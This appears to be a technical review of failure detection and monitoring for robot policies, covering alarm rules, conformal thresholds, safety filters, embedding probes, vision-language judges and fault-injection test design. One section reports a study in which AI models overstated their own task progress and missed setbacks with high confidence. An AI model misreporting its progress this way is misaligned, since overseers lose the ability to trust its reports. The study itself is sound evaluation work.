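Suppose two signals each have a 5 percent false-alarm limit. If the monitor raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds, the combined rate can't exceed 5 percent, because every combined alarm is also an alarm from each signal. If either signal alone can raise the alarm, the rate can reach 10 percent. To keep it at or below 5 percent, the tester can set each signal's limit at 2.5 percent, which requires at least 39 calibration rollouts.

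Requiring both signals before raising an alarm can miss more failures than accepting either. If each signal catches 80 percent of failures independently, requiring both catches 64 percent and accepting either catches 96 percent. Real signals are rarely independent. If they catch exactly the same failures, both rules catch 80 percent, and requiring both is better because it can only reduce false alarms. If they catch different failures, requiring both misses most of them. For example, a policy that reaches for the mug's old position may produce unfamiliar images but little uncertainty, so a monitor that requires both signals would not raise an alarm.

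FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are above their thresholds at the same step. If an image looks strange at step 50 and the policy becomes uncertain at step 60, the first signal must still be above its threshold at step 60 to trigger the alarm. Long windows make this overlap more likely because they keep a score high for some time after its cause has gone.

A monitor could instead use a weighted sum of the two scores. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tried this and found no improvement, and it also required choosing the weights.

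### FIPER

FIPER combines two scores, RND-OE and ACE, and raises an alarm only if both windowed scores exceed their thresholds. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm if either score does, and tested both rules with three kinds of threshold. One kind is set separately for each step, so it adapts as the task progresses but has no guarantee for the whole rollout. Detection time is the average time at which correct alarms are raised, expressed as a fraction of the maximum rollout length.

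| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Both | Separate for each step | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.20 |
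| Either | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The researchers' main results, an accuracy of 0.78 and a detection time of 0.30, come from the third row, so the conformal false-alarm limit doesn't apply to them. The conformal band reaches the same accuracy with less than half as many false alarms, but it misses more failures and raises alarms later. The very early alarms in the "either" rows mean little, because a monitor that raises an alarm in nearly every rollout will also raise one early in the failed rollouts.

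Römer, Kobras and colleagues take the 92 percent in the third row as evidence that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. However, the thresholds in that row are so low that both scores also exceeded them in a third of successful rollouts. With the two conformal thresholds, both scores were high in only 59 to 72 percent of failures.

The results by task, from the same setup as the third row, show where the combination helped.

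| Task | Test rollouts | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Balanced accuracy, FIPER / ACE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks into boxes (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| PushT (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Push a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.96 / 0.80 |

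On average, FIPER was more accurate than ACE alone (0.78 versus 0.74), but four-fifths of this difference comes from the chair task. In that task, adding RND-OE reduced false alarms from 40 to 7 percent of successful rollouts, a difference of only about four rollouts. In the 1,500 simulated rollouts, adding RND-OE made almost no difference. These results are weak evidence that requiring both signals is better than using ACE alone. ACE alone was also faster, with an average detection time of 0.25.

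### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues used the opposite rule in VLA-FAIL, which raises an alarm if either of two signals, ACC or LLMD, crosses a constant conformal threshold. ACC compares successive plans, and LLMD measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. The researchers used 20 successful rollouts to calibrate each threshold at a 5 percent limit. The table gives unweighted averages for two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on five of the six real-robot tasks. It omits the Cups task, whose published threshold results are identical for both policies and may contain an error.

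| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| ACC alone | 64% | 8% |
| LLMD alone | 52% | 5% |
| VLA-FAIL (either) | 77% | 10% |

The averages don't show how much detection rates varied between tasks. When X-VLA opened drawers, LLMD caught 96 percent of failures and ACC caught 40 percent. When π0.5 handled blocks, LLMD caught 3 percent and ACC caught 82 percent. A monitor that raised an alarm only when both signals did would have caught at most 40 percent of failures in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

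Some of VLA-FAIL's advantage comes from its higher false-alarm limit, since two signals at 5 percent each allow up to 10 percent together. A fairer comparison would give ACC alone a 10 percent limit. The advantage disappeared when Seligmann and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Across all six tasks, the combination averaged 0.94 with X-VLA, about the same as ACC alone, and 0.77 with π0.5, where ACC alone averaged 0.83. To compute this area, they had to merge the two scores into one, and they describe their simple method for doing so as not strictly optimal.

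LLMD may still be worth adding because it can raise alarms earlier. On the simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, VLA-FAIL with X-VLA scored 0.18 on a measure that combines precision and delay, where lower is better, compared with 0.27 for ACC alone. With π0.5, VLA-FAIL did not improve on ACC alone (0.47 versus 0.46).

The percentages in the table are also less certain than they look. With only 20 calibration rollouts, a 5 percent limit puts the threshold at the highest peak, so one successful rollout with an unusually high peak can make the monitor miss many failures. Some tasks also had very few successful rollouts left for testing. X-VLA failed so often at stacking T-shaped blocks that its false-alarm rate of zero seems to be based on about one successful rollout.

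The two systems ran on different policies and tasks, so neither is clearly better. Requiring both signals to fire can make the monitor usable if each alone raises many false alarms, while accepting either makes more sense if each has few false alarms but misses whole types of failure. A builder can check which case applies by recording which failures each signal catches at the chosen thresholds.

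### After the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This is reasonable for an empty-handed arm above a table, but risky for a vehicle in traffic or an arm pouring hot water. A robot can also move to a safe position, switch to a fallback controller, or ask a person for help. Help takes time to arrive, so the robot usually needs a safe way to wait.

The false alarm rate largely determines which response is practical. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 rollouts and FIPER performs as it did on average with its most sensitive thresholds. It would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones, so a person called each time would find nothing wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. With the conformal band, it would raise about 7 correct alarms and 14 false ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms in surgical assistance, where a late warning could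 lead to injury, than in a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm. A robot could also respond in stages, for example by slowing down when one signal is high and stopping when both are.

In the tests of FIPER and VLA-FAIL, alarms were recorded but nothing responded to them, so the results don't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented. Tests of latent safety filters do measure this. A latent safety filter uses a learned model to predict the result of the policy's next action and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, describes a version called UNISafe.

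UNISafe's model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. UNISafe uses these predictions to train a fallback policy and a safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible. If the robot's margins from failure along the safest available path are 3, 1 and 2, the value is roughly 1, because only the closest approach matters. At each step, UNISafe computes this value for the situation it expects after the main policy's next action. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses another one.

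The predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated car drives into an obstacle that the training data never covered, and the model predicts that the car will reappear somewhere safe. UNISafe therefore measures disagreement within an ensemble of predictors and treats any situation where the disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure to avoid. It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, using recordings that the predictors were not trained on.

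Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks so that the top block lands on the bottom one. They ran each version from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
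| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions and left more attempts unfinished. The simpler measure in the last row doesn't separate lack of knowledge from ordinary noise. It led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot often ran out of time and succeeded less often than with no filter.

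UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm that removes blocks from a Jenga tower. In replays of 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty. Training for this task used 720 recordings, including 90 failures, whereas FIPER and VLA-FAIL need no recorded failures.

The conformal limit in UNISafe limits only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, not how often the robot fails. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar situation and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its camera images. A hardware fault could break that assumption, and a fallback policy may depend on the same faulty part. If the gripper motor is stuck, the fallback policy can't close the fingers either, though it could still keep the arm from lifting.

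## Detectors to compare against, from trained probes to the robot's own reports

A new detector can beat chance and still do worse than an existing one, so its builder should test it against strong alternatives. Most of the detectors described so far learn only from successful rollouts. A detector that also learns from failures, a vision-language model that judges the recording, or the robot's own reports of its progress may do better.

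### SAFE and the embeddings of a failing policy

A probe is a small classifier that reads the embeddings of a larger network. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for VLAs, and researchers usually compare newer probes with it. SAFE takes the embedding from the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns it into an action, and outputs a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, rates each embedding from 0 to 1 and adds up the ratings over the rollout. The other, SAFE-LSTM, also has a memory of earlier steps. Each training rollout has a single label, success or failure. Training raises the score at every step of the failed rollouts and lowers it at every step of the successful ones. Training usually takes less than a minute, and the probe adds less than a millisecond per step.

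The idea came from plots of embeddings from π0-FAST, a VLA, in simulation. When the policy was failing, its embeddings from different tasks fell in the same region. If failures look alike inside the network, a probe could recognize them even in tasks with no recorded failures. Gu and colleagues tested this by leaving some tasks out of the training data, such as three of the ten in LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated household tasks.

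On these unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.78 over four combinations of policy and simulator, and SAFE-LSTM had 0.77. The best other detector had 0.74. It measures how much closer an embedding is to stored failures than to stored successes, which requires no network training. On tasks in the training data, it matched SAFE-MLP at 0.81. SAFE's lead on unseen tasks came from only two of the four combinations.

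On a real arm, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. SAFE-MLP was still the best detector on unseen tasks, but no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.64. The researchers suspect that failures in these more varied tasks have less in common.

A detector that only counted steps would get a perfect score on LIBERO, because LIBERO stops successful rollouts early. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all rollouts of a LIBERO task at the length of the shortest one. This fits Li and colleagues' view that a warning should mark a departure from the expected course rather than elapsed time.

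### Labeling the steps of a failed rollout

In the stuck gripper example, nothing is wrong for the first 39 steps, but SAFE's training would treat all 120 steps as failure. Three newer detectors handle these steps differently. The table shows the target scores in training at three steps of this rollout, assuming a labeler marks the failure at step 60, when the hand rises without the mug.

| Detector | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 90 |
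|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VLA-TuG | 1 | 1 | left out |
| ReAP | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Hide-and-Seek | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed |

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce VLA-TuG in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They reason that a probe trained on the steps after a failure learns to recognize a rollout that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. Their approach needs a failure time for every failed rollout, which Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, supplied from videos for about one cent per failed rollout. The early labels are still misleading for a sudden hardware fault, since nothing at step 20 shows that a motor will stick at step 40.

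Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the marked failure time. They plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate and report the area under this curve up to a 40 percent false-alarm rate, scaled so that 100 is perfect. A detector that raised alarms at random at the first step would score 20. The table gives the results on unseen tasks.

| Test | VLA-TuG | Better version of SAFE |
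|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 48 | 40 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47 | 51 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40 | 42 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47 | 46 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39 | 30 |
| Real robot | 26 | 25 |

VLA-TuG clearly leads in two of the six tests, including the one with entirely new skills. On the real robot, neither probe did much better than random alarms at warning in time.

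VLA-TuG is also calibrated differently from the conformal methods described earlier, which limit only false alarms. It uses both successful and failed rollouts to choose a threshold that, with 90 percent confidence, keeps false alarms below one target and timely detections above another. If no threshold qualifies, it returns none, as happened in four to seven of 14 runs, depending on the targets. In the other runs, both targets held on new rollouts of familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of these runs, compared with at most 21 percent for conformal thresholds. This comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG, because the conformal figure includes the difficult runs for which VLA-TuG returned no threshold.

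After an alarm, the probe also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp. In a demonstration, Podolinsky and colleagues paused a real arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom, moved its wrist camera toward the target and let the policy continue. The grasp succeeded, but they did not measure how often such corrections work.

### Finding the telling moments

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use only the outcome of each rollout and let training find the steps that matter. They assume that a failed rollout contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful rollout. For each pair of one failed and one successful rollout, the penalty during training is

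penalty = max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful rollout)

where m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5, and training pushes the two peaks further apart. The steps before the fault no longer have to score high.

A second penalty applies within each failed rollout. The largest jump in the score is treated as the start of the failure, and the penalty pushes the average score after the jump above the average before it. This works only once the scores carry some information. With the second penalty alone, balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 was 0.58 for OpenVLA and 0.60 for π0. With the first alone it was 0.83 and 0.86, and with both it was 0.84 and 0.89.

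The next table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real cubes | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Hide-and-Seek scores highest in every row, so it is a strong baseline for a new detector. On VLABench, however, it beats a simple comparison with stored embeddings by only 0.01. When Park and colleagues trained a version of their detector to treat every step of a failed rollout as a failure, its balanced accuracy was about 19 points lower with both policies on LIBERO-10.

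### Rating the next actions in advance

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk without needing the VLA's embeddings. One network, the detector, turns the camera image into a short list of numbers and a risk score. Another, the predictor, uses that list and the planned actions to estimate what the list will be after the robot carries them out. The detector then scores this estimate too. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold. In the mug task, it could flag the lift while the empty hand is still at the table, if its training data include similar failures.

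For failed rollouts, the training target rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids having to mark failure times, but it may teach the detector to recognize how late in the task it is.

Liu and colleagues mainly report a version of balanced accuracy that gives more credit for early alarms. For example, an alarm at step 48 of a failed 120-step rollout earns 0.6, whereas ordinary balanced accuracy would give it 1. ReAP scored highest on this measure in all four simulated settings (with OpenVLA, for instance, 0.70 versus 0.62 for SAFE-MLP). On ordinary balanced accuracy, at least one other detector did better than ReAP in three of the four. ReAP's advantage therefore comes mostly from raising alarms earlier, though not necessarily before the mistake.

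With OpenVLA, looking ahead improved balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.74 for the detector alone to 0.76 for the predictor alone and 0.77 for both together. The predictor does use the planned actions, because its accuracy fell to 0.67 when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from another rollout. A predictor retrained without any actions reached 0.63 at best. But a predictor that just repeated the current risk should roughly match the detector's 0.74, so the retraining test probably overstates how much the actions contribute.

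On a real robot, ReAP had higher balanced accuracy than SAFE-MLP for folding cloth (0.71 vs. 0.69), stacking plates (0.90 vs. 0.89) and picking up cubes (0.80 vs. 0.68). The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to plan its actions.

### Training on changed scenes

A probe trained in a tidy scene may give unreliable scores in a cluttered one. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept SAFE's design but added contrast sets, which are slightly altered versions of the original scenes and instructions. For the task of putting a cube in a bowl, they placed a soft toy nearby, changed the background, or reworded the instruction as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They ran the policy under each change and used the new rollouts to train the probe and set its threshold.

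They then tested the probes under larger changes, including new objects and tasks. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table gives averages over nine threshold settings.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
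| π0, real | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row. But with π0 on the real arm, a detector that raised an alarm in every rollout would have had a higher F1 score than either, because most rollouts failed. SAFECAST also had more training data (76 rollouts to SAFE's 44 in that row), so some of its gain may come from the extra data rather than the altered scenes.

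Rajaprakash and colleagues found that changing both images and instructions worked better than changing only one. They also found that a probe trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set using real rollouts, worked better than one trained on their small real data set. They caution that the probe may still be unreliable under changes unlike those in the contrast sets.

### The cost of failure data

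The better a policy is, the longer it takes to collect failures. If it succeeds half the time, collecting 30 failures takes about 60 rollouts, or 12 minutes of robot time for the 12-second mug task. If it succeeds 95 percent of the time, it takes about 600 rollouts, or two hours, not counting the time to reset the table. Some failures also cause damage. A probe that reads embeddings may need new rollouts after each policy update, because both the embeddings and the typical mistakes can change.

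The failures recorded for training also affect what a probe can recognize. In the studies above, policies failed mostly through their own mistakes, so the results provide little evidence about whether probes can detect broken motors or frozen cameras. A probe might still catch the stuck gripper once the hand rises, because the empty hand looks much as it does after a missed grasp.

A new detector that learns only from successes may score lower than these probes and still be useful where nobody has recorded failures. A fair report would compare it with both kinds of detector and state how many failures each one used. The tester should also run every detector on the same rollouts instead of copying published figures, which can vary with the test setup. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for SAFE-MLP on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones,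 while Liu and colleagues measured 0.69 with a different data split and other threshold settings.

### Vision-language models that judge a recording

A vision-language model can judge a recording without access to the policy and, if it is a general-purpose model, without any training on robot failures. Such a model forms half of Sentinel, the monitor described earlier. Training on failures may improve it, but large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, therefore make failures by altering successful rollouts:

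- **Plans.** A language model replaces one object or destination in a correct plan, or a simple program swaps, deletes or inserts steps.
- **Simulated actions.** The simulator repeats part of a task with an error. For example, the hand reaches the object but the fingers don't close, or they close beside it.
- **Real recordings.** The arm can't repeat the action, so the researchers keep the images and change the instruction to one that the robot did not follow. Alternatively, they replace the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened.

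This produced more than 36,000 examples, about half of them successes. Guardian, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on them to compare images from before and after each part of a task, write out its reasoning and decide whether the robot succeeded. On three sets of real recordings it had not trained on, Guardian classified 77 to 86 percent of actions correctly, compared with 77 to 80 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Training on simulated failures alone had brought no consistent gain on real recordings. But the altered real recordings contain no real slips or near misses, and Guardian classified at least one failed grasp of a plate as a success. Specialized training may also do harm. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than most general-purpose ones.

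Pacaud and colleagues also let a real robot replan or try again up to three times whenever the model reported a failure. Each condition had 60 attempts.

| Model that checks the robot | Normal attempts completed | Attempts completed when a person moved or swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same model without the failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Without the failure training, the model lowered the robot's success rate in normal attempts because it was poor at telling successes from failures. It still helped a lot when someone interfered, which means much of the benefit in those cases came from letting the robot try again.

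Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per check, or 0.7 seconds if it is trained on written reasoning but outputs only its answer. It judges an action only after the action ends, so it is better suited to deciding whether to retry than to stopping a moving arm. Speed is also a problem for continuous monitoring. Park and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, judge each frame of LIBERO-10 rollouts. It took 2.3 seconds per frame and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with a millisecond and 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. But they counted a rollout as failed if the model flagged even one frame, which makes false alarms likely.

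### Asking the robot itself

Some robots use a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, to choose actions such as "open the door". The same model can report how the task is going, which adds little overhead and needs no separate detector. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such reports are in simulated homes and offices. They gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to finding and eating bread before lying down.

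In each round, the model received a camera image, a written list of visible objects and their states, and a history of its actions and reports. It then reported which task requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a regression (the loss of something already achieved), and which requirements it would meet by the end. It gave its confidence in each answer. It also predicted the outcome before starting and judged it afterward. The researchers checked the reports against the simulator's record and counted a list of requirements as correct only if it matched exactly.

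To keep models from assuming that every action worked, the simulator could disturb the task in 17 ways.

| Kind of disturbance | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An action has no effect | 7 | A door does not open |
| An action stops partway | 3 | The agent walks only part of the way |
| An object ends up in the wrong place | 2 | Trash lands beside the bin |
| The agent is no longer ready to act | 3 | A tool drops just before use |
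| The agent is too far away | 1 | It moves out of the required range |
| The lights come back on | 1 | This happens as the agent tries to lie down |

Whenever at least one of these disturbances could apply, the simulator triggered one with 80 percent probability, up to two times in simple tasks and three in harder ones. The model received no error message and had to detect the effect from its next observation. Suitable moments were rare enough that 49 percent of the 800 attempts had no disturbance, and the average was 0.92 disturbances per attempt.

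All eight models overestimated their progress, mostly late in the task. In the last third of their reports, they claimed on average 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points more progress than they had made, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easier to judge early on, when a model is usually right to report that it has achieved nothing yet, and that later it has to check whether new actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. Forecasts of the final outcome started out too optimistic and improved as the task went on, but even after it ended, the models generally overestimated what they had completed.

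The models recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed. Another model sorted these errors by cause and found that GPT-6 Luna had acted on the wrong object in 71 percent of its cases. The models also often missed regressions. In one case, the agent dropped its bread, and the model concluded from the empty hand that the agent had eaten it, although the bread lay in view on the floor and the agent was as hungry as before. In another, DeepSeek's model dropped a mop it needed and reported with 99 percent confidence that nothing had changed.

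### Confidence and calibration error

A monitor could still use these reports if a model were less confident when it was wrong. The AUROC of confidence, computed over correct and wrong reports, measures this. Expected calibration error measures something else, namely whether the stated percentages match how often the model is right. It sorts the reports into ten ranges of confidence and computes

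calibration error = Σ p × |accuracy − average confidence|

where p is the share of reports in each range. Suppose a model states 99 percent confidence in 50 correct reports and 92 percent in 50 wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But all 100 reports fall in the top range, where average confidence is 95.5 percent and accuracy is 50 percent, so the calibration error is 45.5 points. An operator who took the percentages literally would trust every report, while a monitor with a threshold at 95 percent would separate right from wrong perfectly.

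Yang and colleagues recalibrated the confidence values with a formula that lowers or stretches them without changing their order:

new confidence = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Here q is the stated confidence, logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), and σ is its inverse. With a = 1 and b = −2, for example, 99 percent becomes 93 percent and 95 percent becomes 72 percent. They fitted a and b on some of the tasks and tested the fit on the others. The table shows the range across the eight models, with calibration error in percentage points.

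| Report | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | 0.72–0.87 | 14–55 | 7–13 |
| Current progress | 0.63–0.93 | 5–23 | 4–9 |
| Effect of the last action | 0.53–0.83 | 6–30 | 0–7 |
| Forecast during the task | 0.72–0.81 | 9–45 | 4–8 |
| Judgment afterward | 0.69–0.86 | 9–35 | 9–14 |

Confidence carries some information in every row, but least for reports on the last action, which matter most for catching a fault quickly. Recalibration reduced the calibration error for all models and types of report, though it can't make confidence better at separating correct reports from wrong ones. For Gemini's reports on its last action, the error fell from 20 points to 0.03. However, the recalibrated values all lay in a narrow range near the model's average accuracy, so they were accurate on average but almost useless for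 choosing which reports to check.

Yang and colleagues suggest using recalibrated confidence to decide when to check again or call a person. Recalibration needs some tasks with known outcomes. The results may not carry over to real robots, which have noisier sensors and seldom have an accurate written list of nearby objects.

The final table compares what these detectors need with what they can detect.

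| Detector | What it needs | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on embeddings (SAFE, SAFECAST, VLA-TuG, Hide-and-Seek) | Access to the policy's embeddings; successful and failed rollouts; failure times for VLA-TuG | Failures that resemble recorded ones, sometimes in new tasks | Weaker on unfamiliar tasks, especially on real robots |
| ReAP | Camera images and planned actions; successful and failed rollouts | Visible trouble now, or trouble that the next actions are likely to cause | Faults that images do not show |
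| Vision-language model | Images and the instruction; failure examples only if someone trains it further | Wrong objects, missed steps and actions without a visible result | Slow, and often late |
| The robot's own reports | A model that can describe its progress; known outcomes for recalibration | Lack of progress and some failed actions | Overestimates progress and misses regressions |

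## Designing a test with injected, randomized faults

Hardware faults, which the tests of failure probes mostly left out, are too rare for a tester to wait for. If a gripper motor sticks once in 10,000 rollouts of the mug task, recording 20 of these faults would take about 200,000 rollouts, or 28 days of continuous running.

In fault injection, the tester causes a fault on purpose instead of waiting for one to occur. The tester can repeat the same fault for every detector and knows the exact step at which it began. Li and colleagues argue that a claim of early warning needs a checked label for when the trouble started, and fault injection provides that label.

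### Choosing what to break

A fault can affect a robot's sensors, the timing of their data, its motors or the way it moves. Mittag and colleagues cover all four in a benchmark built around LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight sensor readings and three engines. Each fault has a severity between 0 and 1, and the table shows its effect at 0.5.

| Where it acts | Fault | Effect at severity 0.5 |
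|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Noise | Adds random errors half as large as each reading's normal variation |
| Sensors | Dropout | Sets each reading to zero on 40 percent of steps |
| Sensors | Broken correlation | Shuffles half of the readings over time |
| Sensors | Regime switch | Shifts every reading by one standard deviation and doubles its variance |
| Timing | Delay | Substitutes the readings from five steps earlier |
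| Motors | Stuck actuator | Repeats an old engine command half of the time |
| Movement | Changed dynamics | Makes every change in the craft's state 1.75 times as large |
| Movement | Action-conditioned dynamics | Does the same, but only when the policy fires the main engine |
| Movement | Gradual drift | Builds up to the same change over 200 steps |

A fault's location affects which methods can detect it. For example, a test with only sensor faults would favor checks that compare sensors, even though those checks miss a stuck motor.

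Shuffling a sensor's readings over time breaks their correlation with the other sensors, but it also makes them jump. Hand heights of 10, 11, 12 and 13 cm might become 12, 10, 13 and 11 cm, and a detector could catch the fault from these jumps without comparing any sensors. A cleaner test would replace one joint's readings with those from the same steps of another good rollout, so that each reading looks normal and only the combination is wrong.

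Noise can also change its pattern without changing its size, as in the tests of DEXTER described earlier. Nasvytis and colleagues generate the correlated noise with

Y(t) = φY(t−1) + ε(t)

where Y(t) is the error at step t, ε(t) is a new random number, and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. Each rollout begins with φ = 0, which makes the errors independent, and φ rises partway through. In another version, the error carries over from two steps earlier, so neighboring errors remain unrelated.

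Anyone who repeats this test also has to multiply ε by √(1 − φ²) to keep the size of the errors constant. With φ = 0.95, the value that Nasvytis and colleagues use to illustrate the noise, this factor is 0.31. Without it, the errors would settle at 3.2 times their former size, and a detector could flag them by size alone.

Correlated noise harms a robot because it doesn't average out quickly. Suppose the hand-position reading has a typical error of 0.5 cm. The average of ten independent errors is typically about 0.16 cm, but if the errors are correlated with φ = 0.95, it is about 0.46 cm, so the hand could miss the mug's handle on the same side for many steps in a row.

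Some injected faults only approximate real ones. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses four sensor faults (noise, shutdown, wrong calibration and drift) and four changes in dynamics (wind from either side, altered gravity and altered parts of the robot). It simulates the wind by changing the policy's commands, for example by canceling some commands to move left and strengthening those to move right.

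Altering a robot's commands is a poor way to simulate some hardware faults. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked individual joints of a simulated arm and, separately, added random noise to its commands. In a plot of the arm's movements, the two conditions formed clearly different groups. This is plausible because random errors partly cancel over time, while a locked joint blocks the same movement at every step.

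### Choosing how severe the fault is

Faults set to the same value on a shared scale from 0 to 1 may not be equally harmful. At 0.5, a delay of five steps may do more or less damage than losing 40 percent of the readings. Nasvytis and colleagues instead chose noise levels by their effect on the task. Light, medium and strong noise lowered the policy's reward, or task score, by about 1, 25 and 50 percent. They trained a separate policy at each level, so the noise matched that policy's training data until the pattern changed.

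Danesh and Fern avoided faults that would quickly make the robot fall or crash, because a crash is trivial to detect. They altered at most 20 percent of the sensor readings and used trial runs to set the size of the other changes. In Cartpole, the simulated pole-balancing task, the policy averaged 500 points without faults and 405 to 448 with them, depending on the fault.

The same fault can have very different effects in different parts of a robot. In Jo and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 97 percent of simulated rollouts with a healthy arm, but in only 0 to 87 percent with one joint locked, depending on the joint. The failures with the second joint locked reveal little about the policy, because many of the tasks had become physically impossible. Failures under added friction are easier to interpret, because the arm can still reach every position. Raising friction 150-, 200- and 300-fold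 in one joint at a time reduced average success to 61, 58 and 55 percent.

Testing a detector at several fault severities shows where it starts to work, while testing at only one can be misleading. When Mittag and colleagues made changes in the spacecraft's state 15 percent larger, PEDM, the ensemble of learned motion models, had an AUROC of 0.61. When they made the changes 120 percent larger, its AUROC was 0.93.

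### Choosing when the fault begins

Suppose the gripper always sticks at step 40. A program that reads no sensors and always raises an alarm at step 41 would catch every fault one step after onset. If the onsets were instead spread evenly over steps 11 to 90, the same program would raise its alarm before the fault began in 61 percent of faulty rollouts.

Recordings of natural faults can have a similar bias. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in a widely used Yahoo data set come near the end of a recording. This is likely because many systems run until they break, which ends the recording. A program that always labels the last point as an anomaly therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

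Danesh and Fern begin each fault at a random step. Nasvytis and colleagues also choose a random step, but at least five steps from the start and end of the rollout. Mittag and colleagues always begin at step 166 of 500. This fixed start gives every run a long normal period and a longer faulty one, but every fault begins at about the same stage of the flight.

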